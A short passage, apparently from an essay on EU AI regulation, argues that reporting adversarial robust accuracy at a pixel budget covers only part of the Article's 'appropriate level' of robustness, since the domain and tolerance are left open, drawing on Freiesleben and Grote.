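A developer who reports 71% robust accuracy at 8/255 has therefore addressed only part of what the Article describes. The Article requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but doesn't specify which changes a system must withstand or how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The domain and the tolerance, in Freiesleben and Grote's terms, are therefore still open, and a benchmark that adopted the customary pixel budgets would bring back the assumption of minimal changes.
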